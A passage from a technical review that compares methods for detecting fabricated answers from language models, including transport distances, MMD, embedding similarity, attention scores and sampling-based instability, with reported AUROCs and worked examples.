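| 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 (full transport) | 2 | 1.3 |

Partial transport can also leave part of the answer unmatched, which is dangerous in a fabrication detector. If half of an answer copies the sentence at 0 and the other half is invented and lies at 100, matching only a fifth of the mass gives a distance of zero, because that fifth can all come from the copied half. One-sided transport would give a distance of 48 for the same answer.

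Unbalanced transport replaces the fixed totals with penalties. Apart from a smoothing term that speeds up the calculation, Arase and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,c(x_i,y_j) + \tau_a D(P\mathbf{1}, a) + \tau_b D(P^\top\mathbf{1}, b)$$

Here $P\mathbf{1}$ and $P^\top\mathbf{1}$ are the amounts the plan actually sends and delivers, $a$ and $b$ are the intended amounts, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and intended amounts. A large $\tau_a$ forces the plan to account for nearly all the answer, while a small $\tau_b$ lets it leave irrelevant evidence unmatched. Setting $\tau_b$ to zero with a very large $\tau_a$ approximates one-sided transport.

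Arase and colleagues tested these methods on matching words between pairs of English sentences. In one dataset, 63.8% of words had no counterpart in the other sentence. When the methods were not trained on labelled matches, the best form of transport depended on how many words lacked counterparts. That would make it hard to choose one form for retrieved evidence, because the proportion of relevant text varies between questions.

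*OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of one-sided transport to find translated words that no source word supports. Every translated word must send out all its mass, but source words may go unmatched. The method adds a "null" destination that can take any amount of mass and is equally far from every translated word, usually at the median distance between the two sentences' words. Mass sent to the null counts towards the fabrication score. Huang and colleagues report that the method performs about as well as leading detectors on 2,865 translations covering 18 language pairs.

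Their method would need changes to handle retrieved evidence. Each source word can receive only its own share of the mass, which suits a translation of roughly the same length as its source. In the five-sentence example, the copied answer could place only a fifth of its mass on the sentence it quotes and another fifth on the sentence at distance 1. At least 40% of the mass would go to the null and count as unsupported, even though the answer is an exact quotation.

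No published study appears to have tested partial or unbalanced transport on retrieved evidence. One-sided transport amounts to scoring each part of an answer by its nearest match in the evidence, a method that has been studied more, though under other names.

### Tests of nearest-match scores

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) scores an answer by finding the highest cosine similarity between its embedding and any passage's embedding, then subtracting that from 1. This is one-sided transport with the whole answer as a single point. Sinha averages this score with two others, one that measures the share of answer tokens with no close match in the evidence and one that uses an entailment model to find the least supported sentence. The table shows the results with a threshold set to catch about 95% of fabrications.

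| Test set | Fabrications caught | Supported answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio, biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth, answers and summaries by six models | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval, plausible false answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The combined score worked perfectly only when the false answer belonged to a different question. On HaluEval, it flagged every supported answer, and each of the three scores alone did almost as badly. The WikiBio figure is less certain because only about 19 of the 238 biographies were free of fabrication.

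Less demanding thresholds did not help the embedding-based score much. The average score on HaluEval was 0.332 for fabrications and 0.302 for supported answers, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 0.56. At a threshold that caught 67% of fabrications, the score also flagged about 78% of supported answers, which is worse than flagging at random. GPT-4o-mini, which Sinha asked to judge the answers directly, also caught 67% of fabrications but flagged only 7% of supported answers.

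Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, links the question, passages and answer sentences in a graph wherever their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.4. One measure, coverage, is the share of answer sentences linked to at least one passage. One minus coverage is the one-sided transport cost when linked pairs are at distance 0 and all other pairs are at distance 1. The other measures include how many passages support each sentence and how well the passages agree.

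Shen tested the graph on 5,767 answers from RAGTruth, in which people had marked the unsupported words. Coverage alone had an AUROC of 0.589. A classifier that combined all five measures did slightly worse, at 0.556, even though it was trained on labelled answers. In one case, GPT-4 explained how to clean under a laptop keyboard and added a step that the passages did not support. The answer still received the highest possible support score because its wording closely followed the passages.

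Shen found that fabrications by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B had more graph support on average than those models' supported answers, while the reverse held for three Llama 2 models. This could mean that stronger models invent claims that sound more like the evidence, as Sinha also argues. But this result used a threshold of 0.4, and at 0.6 and 0.7 supported answers had more graph support for all six models. The GPT-4 test set also contained only about six fabrications.

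### Distance from the question

Marin (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, compares an answer's distance from the question with its distance from the evidence. For answer $r$, question $q$ and context $c$ (the retrieved text), the index is

$$\text{SGI} = \frac{\theta(r,q)}{\theta(r,c)}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between two embeddings. A value above 1 means that the answer is closer to the evidence than to the question. Marin expects fabrications to score lower, because a model that fails to use the evidence may simply rework the question.

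On 5,000 HaluEval answers, the average index was 1.19 for supported answers and 0.91 for fabrications. The AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.82 with five embedding models. It rose from 0.72 to 0.83 as the angle between question and evidence increased. Marin had predicted this from the triangle inequality, which implies that when the question and evidence are close together, an answer can't be much nearer to one than to the other.

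Most of Marin's signal comes from the question rather than the evidence, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Sinha's on the same benchmark. The gap between fabrications and supported answers, in standard deviations, was 1.39 to 1.62 for distance from the question, 0.38 to 0.45 for distance from the evidence, and 0.92 to 1.28 for the full index. With all five embedding models, distance from the question alone separated the two groups better than the index did. If HaluEval's fabrications restate the question more often than its correct answers do, the index may be detecting that difference in phrasing instead of a lack of support.

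The index had no such advantage on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. Its AUROC there was 0.478, slightly below chance. Marin gives the example of two explanations of the seasons, one based on axial tilt and the other on the Earth's distance from the Sun. They share a topic, so angles between embeddings barely separate the true one from the false one.

### Semantic Divergence Metrics

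Halperin (2025), in *Prompt-Response Semantic Divergence Metrics for Faithfulness Hallucination and Misalignment Detection*, treats the whole prompt, including any documents in it, as the evidence. The method combines full transport with a comparison of topics:

1. A language model rewrites the prompt in ten ways that keep its meaning, and the tested model answers each version four times.
2. An embedding model turns every sentence of the prompts and answers into a vector.
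3. A clustering algorithm groups all these sentences into topics. Prompt and answer sentences go into the same clusters, so their topics are directly comparable.
4. For each rewritten prompt, the method computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the topics of the prompt and those of its answers. With base-2 logarithms, this runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no shared topics. The method averages the ten results.
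5. Without using the clusters, it computes W1 between all the prompt sentences and all the answer sentences, with straight-line distance as the ground cost.

The final score is

$$S_H = \frac{0.7\,D_{JS} + 0.3\,W_1}{H(P)}$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the average divergence and $H(P)$ is the entropy of the prompt's topics. Dividing by the entropy is meant to allow for prompts that cover many topics.

Halperin tested the score on GPT-4o in two experiments. The first used three prompts that should produce progressively less stable answers: facts about the Hubble telescope, an interpretation of *Hamlet* and an invented ethical dilemma about artificial intelligence. The second used four prompts, the last of which forced a fabrication by asking for a connection between quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the force that binds quarks) and Baroque music.

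| Experiment and prompt | Topic divergence | W1 | Prompt entropy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Hubble telescope | 0.449 | 0.816 | 1.917 | 0.292 |
| 1: *Hamlet* | 0.485 | 0.878 | 1.830 | 0.330 |
| 1: Invented dilemma | 0.663 | 0.850 | 1.215 | 0.592 |
| 2: Hubble telescope | 0.233 | 0.667 | 1.867 | 0.195 |
| 2: Keynes and Hayek | 0.168 | 0.671 | 2.248 | 0.142 |
| 2: Trends in AI | 0.120 | 0.742 | 1.918 | 0.160 |
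| 2: Forced fabrication | 0.094 | 0.728 | 2.585 | 0.110 |

In the first experiment, the final score rose in the intended order, but W1 did not, because *Hamlet* had a larger W1 than the invented dilemma. Much of the rise in the final score came from dividing by prompt entropy, which increased the ratio of the dilemma's score to the Hubble prompt's from 1.29 to 2.03.

In the second experiment, the forced fabrication had the lowest score. GPT-4o gave nearly the same invented response each time, with topics that closely matched the prompt's. Halperin concludes that the score measures semantic stability, not factual correctness. W1 was higher for the forced fabrication and the speculative forecast than for the two factual prompts, but low topic divergence and high prompt entropy outweighed it in the fabrication's score.

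Semantic entropy was also lowest for the prompt that forced a fabrication, at 0.63, against 1.94 to 2.30 for the other three prompts. Halperin therefore adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the answer's topics from the prompt's, to measure how much new material the model introduces. A response that is low on both this measure and the main score is either a trivial answer or a confident fabrication. The metrics cannot distinguish these two, although this is the most important case, so Halperin suggests asking another language model whether the prompt was trivial.

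The experiments used seven prompts and had no labels for individual answers, so they cannot yield an AUROC. The prompts set tasks instead of supplying passages to answer from, so the experiments hardly test the method on retrieved evidence. Halperin found that typical scores differed too much between kinds of task for one fixed threshold to work. As in the five-sentence example, a long prompt full of background would also increase the W1 term for a short, accurate answer.

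### A statistical test on hidden states

Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, compare the hidden states of a prompt with those of a single answer. They use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can also compare answers sampled at different temperatures. MMD has no transport plan. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that gives the similarity of two points, and compares similarity within each group with similarity between the groups:

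$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are random tokens from the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are random tokens from the answer, and $E$ is the average. If the two groups have the same distribution, the three terms cancel. Oblovatny and colleagues use the kernel $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert_1/\sigma}$, where the bandwidth $\sigma$ is the median distance between tokens.

MMD can have the same problem as full transport, depending on the kernel's bandwidth. In the five-sentence example with a bandwidth of 2, squared MMD is 0.60 for the copied answer and 0.41 for the answer at 2.5, counting each point's similarity to itself. A bandwidth of 0.5 gives 0.79 and 0.91, which is the right order. With a narrow kernel, an exact match lowers the distance and distant evidence has little effect, much as in one-sided transport.

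The method takes its vectors from attention heads, parallel units within each layer that each compute a vector for every token by taking a weighted average of information from other tokens. The researchers use labelled answers to select up to six heads. They rank the heads by how much higher the average score is for fabrications than for supported answers, then keep the number of top heads that gives the best AUROC on the labelled answers.

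Each head's score comes from a test of whether prompt and answer tokens could come from the same distribution. The wild bootstrap gives the tokens random weights 2,048 times and recalculates MMD each time. Neighbouring tokens receive correlated weights because their vectors tend to be alike. The p-value is roughly the share of recalculated values at least as large as the original. If 20 are, the p-value is 21/2,049, or about 0.01, and the head's score is 1 minus that, or 0.99. The final score is the average over the selected heads.

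The test checks whether a prompt and its answer differ in distribution, so a score of 0.99 does not mean a 99% chance of fabrication. A supported answer can differ from a long passage because it is short and covers one point.

The table compares this method's AUROC with that of two scores that need no labels. Semantic entropy used 20 extra answers, while MMD and maximum entropy, a score based on token probabilities, used only one. For the "inference data" column, the researchers chose the heads using labelled sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset for testing entailment, instead of labelled fabrications.

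| Dataset | Model | MMD, labelled fabrications | MMD, inference data | Semantic entropy | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth questions | Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| RAGTruth questions | Llama-2-7B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| RAGTruth questions | Llama-2-13B | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| RAGTruth summaries | Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| RAGTruth summaries | Llama-2-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
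| RAGTruth summaries | Llama-2-13B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| SQuAD | Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD | Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SQuAD | Llama-2-13B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| CoQA | Mistral-7B | 0.73 | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| CoQA | Llama-2-7B | 0.68 | – | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| CoQA | Llama-2-13B | 0.84 | – | 0.76 | 0.66 |

MMD clearly beat semantic entropy on the RAGTruth questions, but maximum entropy, which uses no labels, did nearly as well as MMD. On the RAGTruth summaries, most scores were not far above chance. MMD did best on SQuAD, where GPT-4o had labelled the answers. On CoQA, semantic entropy beat MMD for two of the three models. The paper's main results for XSum, another summary dataset, are identical to those for SQuAD, probably because of a copying error. In the later tables, MMD scores only 0.55 to 0.60 on XSum.

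The version without labelled fabrications is riskier than its average suggests. For Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, choosing heads with SNLI reduced the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.54. Choosing them with MNLI, another set of labelled sentence pairs, gave AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.43 on SQuAD for all three models, which is worse than guessing. Someone without labelled fabrications could not tell which set to use.

Fabrications may not always lie further from the prompt. The prompt contains the question as well as the passages, and Marin found that fabrications on HaluEval were unusually close to the question. A distance from the whole prompt mixes distance from the question with distance from the passages. The published comparison does not include a Wasserstein distance on the same attention heads, so it does not show whether MMD or transport works better.

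### Transport on attention to the source

Attention weights offer a way to check, without comparing meanings, whether a model used its source. A traditional neural translation system has two parts, one that reads the source sentence and one that writes the translation. The second part gives every source word a weight as it writes each word, and these weights add up to 1. They form a distribution over the source words, so a transport distance can compare them with other distributions.

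*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) averages the last layer's attention weights over all the words of the translation. Its first score, Wass-to-Unif, is the total variation distance between this average and an even spread over the source, so word positions do not matter. For a ten-word source, the score is 0 if attention is even and 0.9 if all of it falls on one word. A high score may indicate a hallucination because, when a translation is not based on the source, attention often concentrates on a full stop or the end-of-sentence marker.

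The second score, Wass-to-Data, uses W1, based on distances between word positions, to compare a translation's attention with that of good translations of similar length, and averages the four smallest W1 values. A third score, Wass-Combo, uses the first score when it is extremely high and Wass-to-Data otherwise. On 3,415 German-to-English translations, the three scores had AUROCs of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.87. The translation system's own length-normalised probability scored 0.83. LaBSE, a separate model that compares sentences across languages, did best with 0.92.

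The two basic scores detected different failures. Wass-to-Unif had an AUROC of 0.96 for translations with no connection to the source, but only 0.70 for those that got stuck repeating phrases. Wass-to-Data scored 0.88 on both. Neither exceeded 0.78 on translations that departed seriously from the source but kept some connection to it.

*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) examined the same translations at each of the system's six layers, using W1 with distances between word positions for both scores. For fully detached translations, Wass-to-Unif was close to chance at the first layer (0.58), peaked at the third (0.95) and fell to 0.75 at the last. At the last layer, it fell below chance for partly detached translations (0.46) and repetitions (0.37), because attention there is concentrated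 whether or not the translation is good. Wass-to-Data was steadier, staying at about 0.80 for repetitions at every layer.

Attention also shifted less between steps in the fabricated translations. The average W1 between the attention at one step and the next was 0.082 for fabrications and 0.124 for correct translations. In correct translations, attention usually moved across the source at first, while in fabricated ones it stayed on a few positions from the first step.

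Onyshchuk and colleagues then applied the method to 1,116 news summaries, using attention from the T5-base model. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries accepted and the share of unfaithful ones caught. Guessing gives 50%. The transport score reached 57.2% on CNN/DailyMail and 57.6% on XSum, while MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against documents, reached 69.9% and 74.3%.

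Even the 57% is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same summaries they used for testing. A classifier they trained on attention features from CNN/DailyMail reached only 44.2% on XSum. They attribute this to models often attending to the right words and then misstating them. Attention can show that a model ignored its source, but it can't detect this kind of error.

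The method does not transfer directly to most current language models either. Their attention covers the instructions, the question, the passages and the partial answer, so a detector would first have to isolate the attention on the passages.

### Why a changed number or negation can escape

Suppose the evidence is the sentence "The trial found no increase in deaths." A false answer might be "The trial found an increase in deaths," and a correct one "Mortality did not rise." The false answer shares nearly all its words with the evidence and the correct one shares almost none, so an embedding may place the false answer closer, as in the example of the treaty dates. Better transport plans cannot fix this, because the error is in the ground cost.

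Matching individual words can also miss a false answer that recombines words from the evidence. If the evidence is "Adults take 40 mg and children take 20 mg," every word of "Children take 40 mg" appears in it, so one-sided transport with word vectors that ignore context gives this false answer a distance of 0. Hidden states would give the two uses of "40" different vectors, but this difference may not be larger than the difference between harmless paraphrases.

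Like W1, MMD changes little in response to a small error in a long answer. If one token's vector changes in an $n$-token answer, MMD can change by at most $\sqrt{2}/n$ when similarities run from 0 to 1 and each token's similarity to itself is included. For a 100-token answer, that is 0.014. In Halperin's method, a sentence with a wrong dose would probably stay in the same topic cluster, which leaves the topic divergence unchanged. Shen's coverage would not change either unless the error lowered the sentence's similarity below the threshold. A model can also attend to the right number in its source and still write a different one.

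*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that checks names, numbers and noun phrases separately. For each one, the method finds the most relevant stretch of evidence and compares spelling, meaning and numerical values. The numerical check divides the count of shared numbers by the count of all distinct numbers in the two texts, so an answer with 400 where the evidence has only 40 scores 0, however similar the sentences are. A separate check looks for contradictions in dates, numbers and relationships.

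These checks provide labels for fine-tuning a language model to mark unsupported items in an answer. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.879 with Llama-2-13B. Exact comparison is still limited because it doesn't check what a number refers to. In the dosing example, "40" appears in the evidence, so the numerical score is ½, and the detector has to identify that the number applies to adults.

Entailment models, which are meant to recognise negation and contradiction, can still mistake supported answers for fabrications. On HaluEval, Sinha's entailment score flagged every supported answer when set to catch about 94% of fabrications. A combination of two entailment models caught 93% of fabrications but flagged 57% of supported answers.

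## Instability and falsehood

When no evidence is available, a detector has only the model's own answers. It can measure their instability, which is only a proxy for falsehood. AvgWD and similar scores measure the scatter within one set of answers to one prompt at one temperature. Comparing two sets can show whether the answers change with the temperature, the phrasing of the question or the version of the model.

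### Comparing two sets of answers

Suppose a model answers a question ten times at a temperature of 0.3 and ten times at 1.0. If we represent each answer as a point, W1 measures how far apart the two sets are. But W1 is almost never zero, even when temperature makes no difference.

If a model answers Queens half the time and Brooklyn half the time at any temperature, and the two answers are a distance of 1 apart, W1 between two sets of its answers is the difference between the sets' shares of Queens. The true distance is 0, but chance alone makes the measured distance average 0.25 with five answers per set, 0.18 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred.

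This error shrinks much more slowly in high dimensions. With $n$ points per set in $d > 2$ dimensions, it is of the order of $n^{-1/d}$, a rate that Peyré and Cuturi's book credits to a 1969 result by Richard Dudley. Halving the error takes $2^d$ times as many answers, which is 8 times as many in three dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. Sentence embeddings often have 384 coordinates. Answers to one question probably vary in far fewer directions, which improves the rate, but ten answers are still too few to trust the raw distance. MMD's error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ in any number of dimensions, though MMD also varies by chance.

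A permutation test shows how large a distance chance alone would produce. If temperature makes no difference, the labels "0.3" and "1.0" are arbitrary, and any other division of the same answers into two sets was equally likely. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the distance $W$ between the two real sets.
2. Pool all the answers and divide them at random into two sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between the new sets. Repeat the random division $B$ times, for example 999.
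4. Count the random divisions with a distance of at least $W$. If there are $r$ of them, the p-value is $(r+1)/(B+1)$.

With small sets, a program can try every possible division instead. Suppose all five answers at 0.3 are Queens, while at 1.0 two are Queens and three are Brooklyn, so W1 is 0.6. There are 252 ways to divide the ten answers into two sets of five. In 42 of them, all three Brooklyns land in the same set and W1 is again 0.6, so the p-value is 42/252, or 0.17. With ten answers per set in the same proportions, W1 is still 0.6 but the p-value is 0.01. The program must reassign whole answers, not single tokens, because the tokens in an answer depend on one another.

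A low p-value indicates that the two distributions differ, but sometimes that difference is expected. Changing the temperature changes a model's probabilities by construction, so with enough answers the test will find a difference for almost any question, and the size of the distance matters more than the p-value. Comparing phrasings or model versions is more informative because the two distributions could be the same. Even then, the difference may be stylistic. If a new version of a model begins every answer by repeating the question, the embeddings shift and the p-value falls, even though the facts in the answers are the same.

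### Tracing the distance across temperatures

Mitsuzawa and Garreau (2025), in *MMD-Flagger*, turn the comparison between temperatures into a fabrication score. They take the answer under test, $h$, and draw $m = 5$ more answers $s_j$ at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. At each temperature they compute

$$\text{MMD}^2 = k(h,h) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j \neq j'} k(s_j, s_{j'}) - \frac{2}{m}\sum_{j} k(h, s_j)$$

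With a linear kernel, where $k$ is the dot product of two vectors, this estimates the squared distance between the answer and the average answer at that temperature. It does not measure how the samples spread around their average.

The score depends on the shape of the curve through the ten values. Mitsuzawa and Garreau expect the curve for a true answer to rise steadily or dip slightly, and the curve for a fabrication to dip deeply. A deep dip could occur if the answer was an unlikely draw. Samples at low temperatures would then all give a different answer, some at middling temperatures would match the one under test, and those at high temperatures would scatter. The score is the drop to the lowest point plus the rise after it, so a curve that falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and climbs to 0.6 scores 0.7. As written, the formula also counts the full rise of a curve that never dips, although the paper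 describes such curves as scoring low.

The test used MUCH, a multilingual benchmark that labels the fabricated parts of each answer. Mitsuzawa and Garreau counted an answer as fabricated if more than half of it was labelled that way. The table gives AUROCs. Every version of MMD-Flagger used the linear kernel, except in the ensemble's final scoring step, which combines several curves. The attention eigenvalues summarise the pattern of a model's attention weights.

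| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD-Flagger, word embeddings | 0.534 | 0.620 | 0.398 |
| MMD-Flagger, last token's hidden state | 0.555 | 0.473 | 0.362 |
| MMD-Flagger, ten largest attention eigenvalues | 0.586 | 0.480 | 0.742 |
| MMD-Flagger, ensemble | 0.624 | 0.516 | 0.754 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.484 | 0.422 | 0.568 |
| EigenScore, last token | 0.549 | 0.398 | 0.579 |
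| Lexical similarity | 0.460 | 0.503 | 0.392 |

Most of these values are close to what guessing would produce. Across the features and both kernels that Mitsuzawa and Garreau tried, 15 of the 42 AUROCs for single features were below 0.5. Another eight were exactly 0.500, probably because the score was the same for every answer. The ensemble did best on two of the three models, but it measures how much the curve fluctuates rather than how deeply it dips, so it barely tests the idea behind the method.

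The established scores also did badly on MUCH, so that benchmark may be hard for methods of this kind. Difficulty does not explain MMD-Flagger's results on TriviaQA, where its AUROC was between 0.495 and 0.587, while kernel language entropy reached 0.828 on the same samples (100 per question, from a Mistral model). In one case, the model named the wrong Glasgow band for a 1985 single. Nine of ten samples at the lowest temperature repeated the error, and samples at higher temperatures named more and more other bands. The distance rose steadily with temperature, so MMD-Flagger missed the fabrication, which kernel language entropy caught.

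The method does not use a permutation test, and its design would not allow a useful one. It compares one answer with five others, so there are only six ways to assign the labels, and the p-value at a single temperature cannot be below 1/6.

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, give a clearer case of a distance that tracks temperature but not truth. They rephrase each question nine times and embed all ten versions and their answers. They assign each phrasing a probability based on how closely it and its answer resemble the others, and assign each answer a probability in a similar way. One of their scores is the Wasserstein distance between these two distributions.

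On SciQ questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo, this distance was larger at the higher of two temperatures for 50% to 71% of questions, depending on which temperatures were compared. For a score unrelated to temperature, the figure would be about 50%. The distance's AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.303, so wrong answers usually had smaller distances than right ones. Semantic entropy rose with temperature on only 11% to 28% of questions, partly because it takes few distinct values and often ties, but its AUROC was 0.679. The AUROCs and the temperature results come from different embedding models, so the comparison is not exact. Song and colleagues' main score, an entropy over phrasings, did well on both tests, with an AUROC of 0.740. They propose sensitivity to temperature as a way to evaluate uncertainty scores without labels, but a score can be sensitive to temperature and still be useless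 for finding errors.

### Distances between labelled answers

In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters 200 questions about recurring events, such as who won a given tournament or prize in 2020 or 2022. They drew 150 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the answers as genuine or fabricated, and its labels matched human ones on 88% of a sample of 1,000. The researchers compared their distances with those from shuffled labels.

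For each question, the researchers listed the distances between pairs of genuine answers and, separately, between pairs of fabricated answers. The Wasserstein distance between the two lists averaged 1.02, compared with 0.34 when they shuffled the labels 100 times. Genuine answers tended to be closer together, which fits the hypothesis that fabrications vary more. That pattern is likely for these questions in any case, since each has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones.

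The real distance exceeded the average shuffled distance for 88% of questions. This criterion is easier to meet than a permutation test's, because distances computed with random labels would also exceed that average for about half of questions.

Computing the separation requires already knowing which answers are false, so it is not a working detector. The position of a single unlabelled answer is also of little use, because distances between genuine and fabricated answers were on average only 1.13 times those within each group. The analysis excluded any question with fewer than five genuine or five fabricated answers, which removed 22% of the questions, including any where a model repeated the same error in all 150 samples.

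Ricco and colleagues also trained a classifier for each question, using labelled answers to find the direction in the embedding space that best separates the two groups. The classifiers labelled the remaining answers with an average accuracy of 87.2%, but calling every answer a fabrication would have been right about 81% of the time. On Mistral-7B's answers, doing so would have scored 87.6%, slightly better than the classifiers' 86.8%. Performance levels off at about 30 to 60 labelled answers per question, and anyone who can label 30 answers to a question usually knows the correct answer already.

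### Errors that do not vary

Sampling cannot reveal an error that every sample contains. If a model gives one particular wrong answer 95% of the time, ten independent samples will all repeat it with probability $0.95^{10}$, or 0.60. With 50 samples the probability falls to 0.08, so at least one sample would usually differ. Seeing a different answer does little to expose the error, because a model that gives the right answer 95% of the time produces the same pattern of agreement.

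Such errors put a ceiling on the AUROC of any scatter score. Let a share $s$ of errors score the same as stable correct answers, and let all other errors score higher than every correct answer. A randomly chosen error then ties with a correct answer with probability $s$, which counts as half a win, and beats it otherwise:

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-s) + \tfrac{1}{2}s = 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

If $s$ is 0.4, the best possible AUROC is 0.80, whatever distance the score uses.

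The size of $s$ in practice is not well known. Tan and colleagues plot the numbers of self-consistent and inconsistent errors for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, but they do not state the share. On SciQ, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent ones stayed level or rose slightly, so $s$ rose with model size. Suppose a small model makes 100 self-consistent and 300 inconsistent errors. Then $s$ is 0.25 and the ceiling is 0.875. If a larger model makes 100 of each, $s$ is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.75. Scatter scores would then become less accurate as models grew and made fewer errors.

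Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. If both kinds of error are compared with the same correct answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by $s$, the share of errors that are self-consistent. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the values were 0.92 and 0.52, so $s = 0.4$ would give an overall AUROC of 0.76, somewhat below the theoretical ceiling.

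*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough check on how common stable errors are. When all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning, that meaning was wrong in 14% to 44% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Calculating $s$, the share of wrong answers that are stable, also requires the share of questions that get unanimous answers and the share of all answers that are wrong. If those shares are 60% and 40%, and a quarter of unanimous answers are wrong, then $s$ is 0.6 × 0.25 / 0.4, or about 0.38.

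In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sampled three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of trivia questions. Each model gave one greedy answer and five more at a temperature of 0.5. Only 3% to 5% of questions got both right and wrong answers. On TriviaQA, about 66% of questions got six right answers and about 30% got six wrong ones. The wrong answers to a question may have differed from one another, so these figures do not give $s$ either. They do show that few questions get a wrong greedy answer but a correct one on resampling at this temperature.

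Changing the text around a question can reveal instability that resampling does not. Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and changed the rest of the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to be accurate or an example question. The models then got 4% to 14% of them wrong. Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal every time, but after an instruction to be truthful it named the Arctic fox. Comparing answers across prompts would detect that change.

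Wasserstein distances between sampled outputs would probably miss the most troublesome fabrications, those a model produces with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi et al., 2025) reports that when models erred despite knowing the answer, between 9% and 43% of the errors came with high certainty, and that these recurred across prompts more than other errors did. In Halperin's experiment, GPT-4o's invented link between quantum physics and Baroque music also stayed the same when the prompt was rephrased.

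Models that are more stable across prompts can even make more errors. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models apply medical concepts across related prompts, and how often they repeat known clinical mistakes when the case is worded differently. Among models with equal benchmark scores, the more consistent ones repeated more of the mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict where the model would make mistakes. The finding is therefore relevant to choosing between models, but not to deciding which of one model's answers to trust.

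### Correct answers that vary

The opposite fault occurs when a question has several correct answers. Asked to name a French river, a model might answer Loire four times, Seine three times and Rhône three times. All ten answers are correct, but semantic entropy is 1.09 nats and 73% of pairs differ in meaning. Both figures are higher than those for the confabulated birthplace, whose 6/3/1 split gave 0.90 nats and 60%. A Wasserstein score has the same problem unless the rivers' vectors lie closer together than the boroughs'.

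This lowers the ceiling further. Suppose a share $v$ of correct answers vary as much as the inconsistent errors do, and each group's scores have the same distribution. The AUROC becomes

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{s+v}{2}$$

With $s = 0.4$ and $v = 0.2$, it is 0.70. Variation in correct answers therefore lowers it as much as the same share of stable errors.

Tan and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of $v$ for questions with a single right answer. If every self-consistent error has the lowest possible score, it ties with stable correct answers and scores below varying ones, so the AUROC on those errors is $(1-v)/2$. The AUROC of 0.36 for a Mistral model on SciQ then implies that about 27% of its correct answers came with samples that differed in meaning. Most of the other AUROCs imply about 10% or less. Two are slightly above 0.5, the formula's maximum, so the assumption holds only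 approximately. These estimates all come from closed questions. There is no comparable measurement here for open questions, where $v$ could be much larger. He and colleagues' weaker results on open-ended programming tasks suggest that it may be.

Changing the temperature does not solve the problem. A lower temperature makes correct answers vary less, but it also makes more errors consistent across samples, which is one reason AvgWD did best at a moderate setting. A better remedy is to sample answers to closed questions, such as whether the Loire is in France. A model that has learned the answer should give it consistently. Farquhar and colleagues' method for biographies does something similar by generating questions about each claim.

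### Reading the logits

Ma and colleagues try to separate stable errors from stable truths by using the size of the logits, which probabilities omit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so two tokens with logits of 12 and 11 have the same probabilities as two with logits of 2 and 1. They argue that larger logits indicate that the model had more training on the material, and so has more knowledge of it.

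Their score, Semantic Energy, starts by sampling $n$ answers and clustering them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. For a cluster $C$, it then averages the logits $z$ of the chosen tokens in each answer, adds up these averages and divides by $n$:

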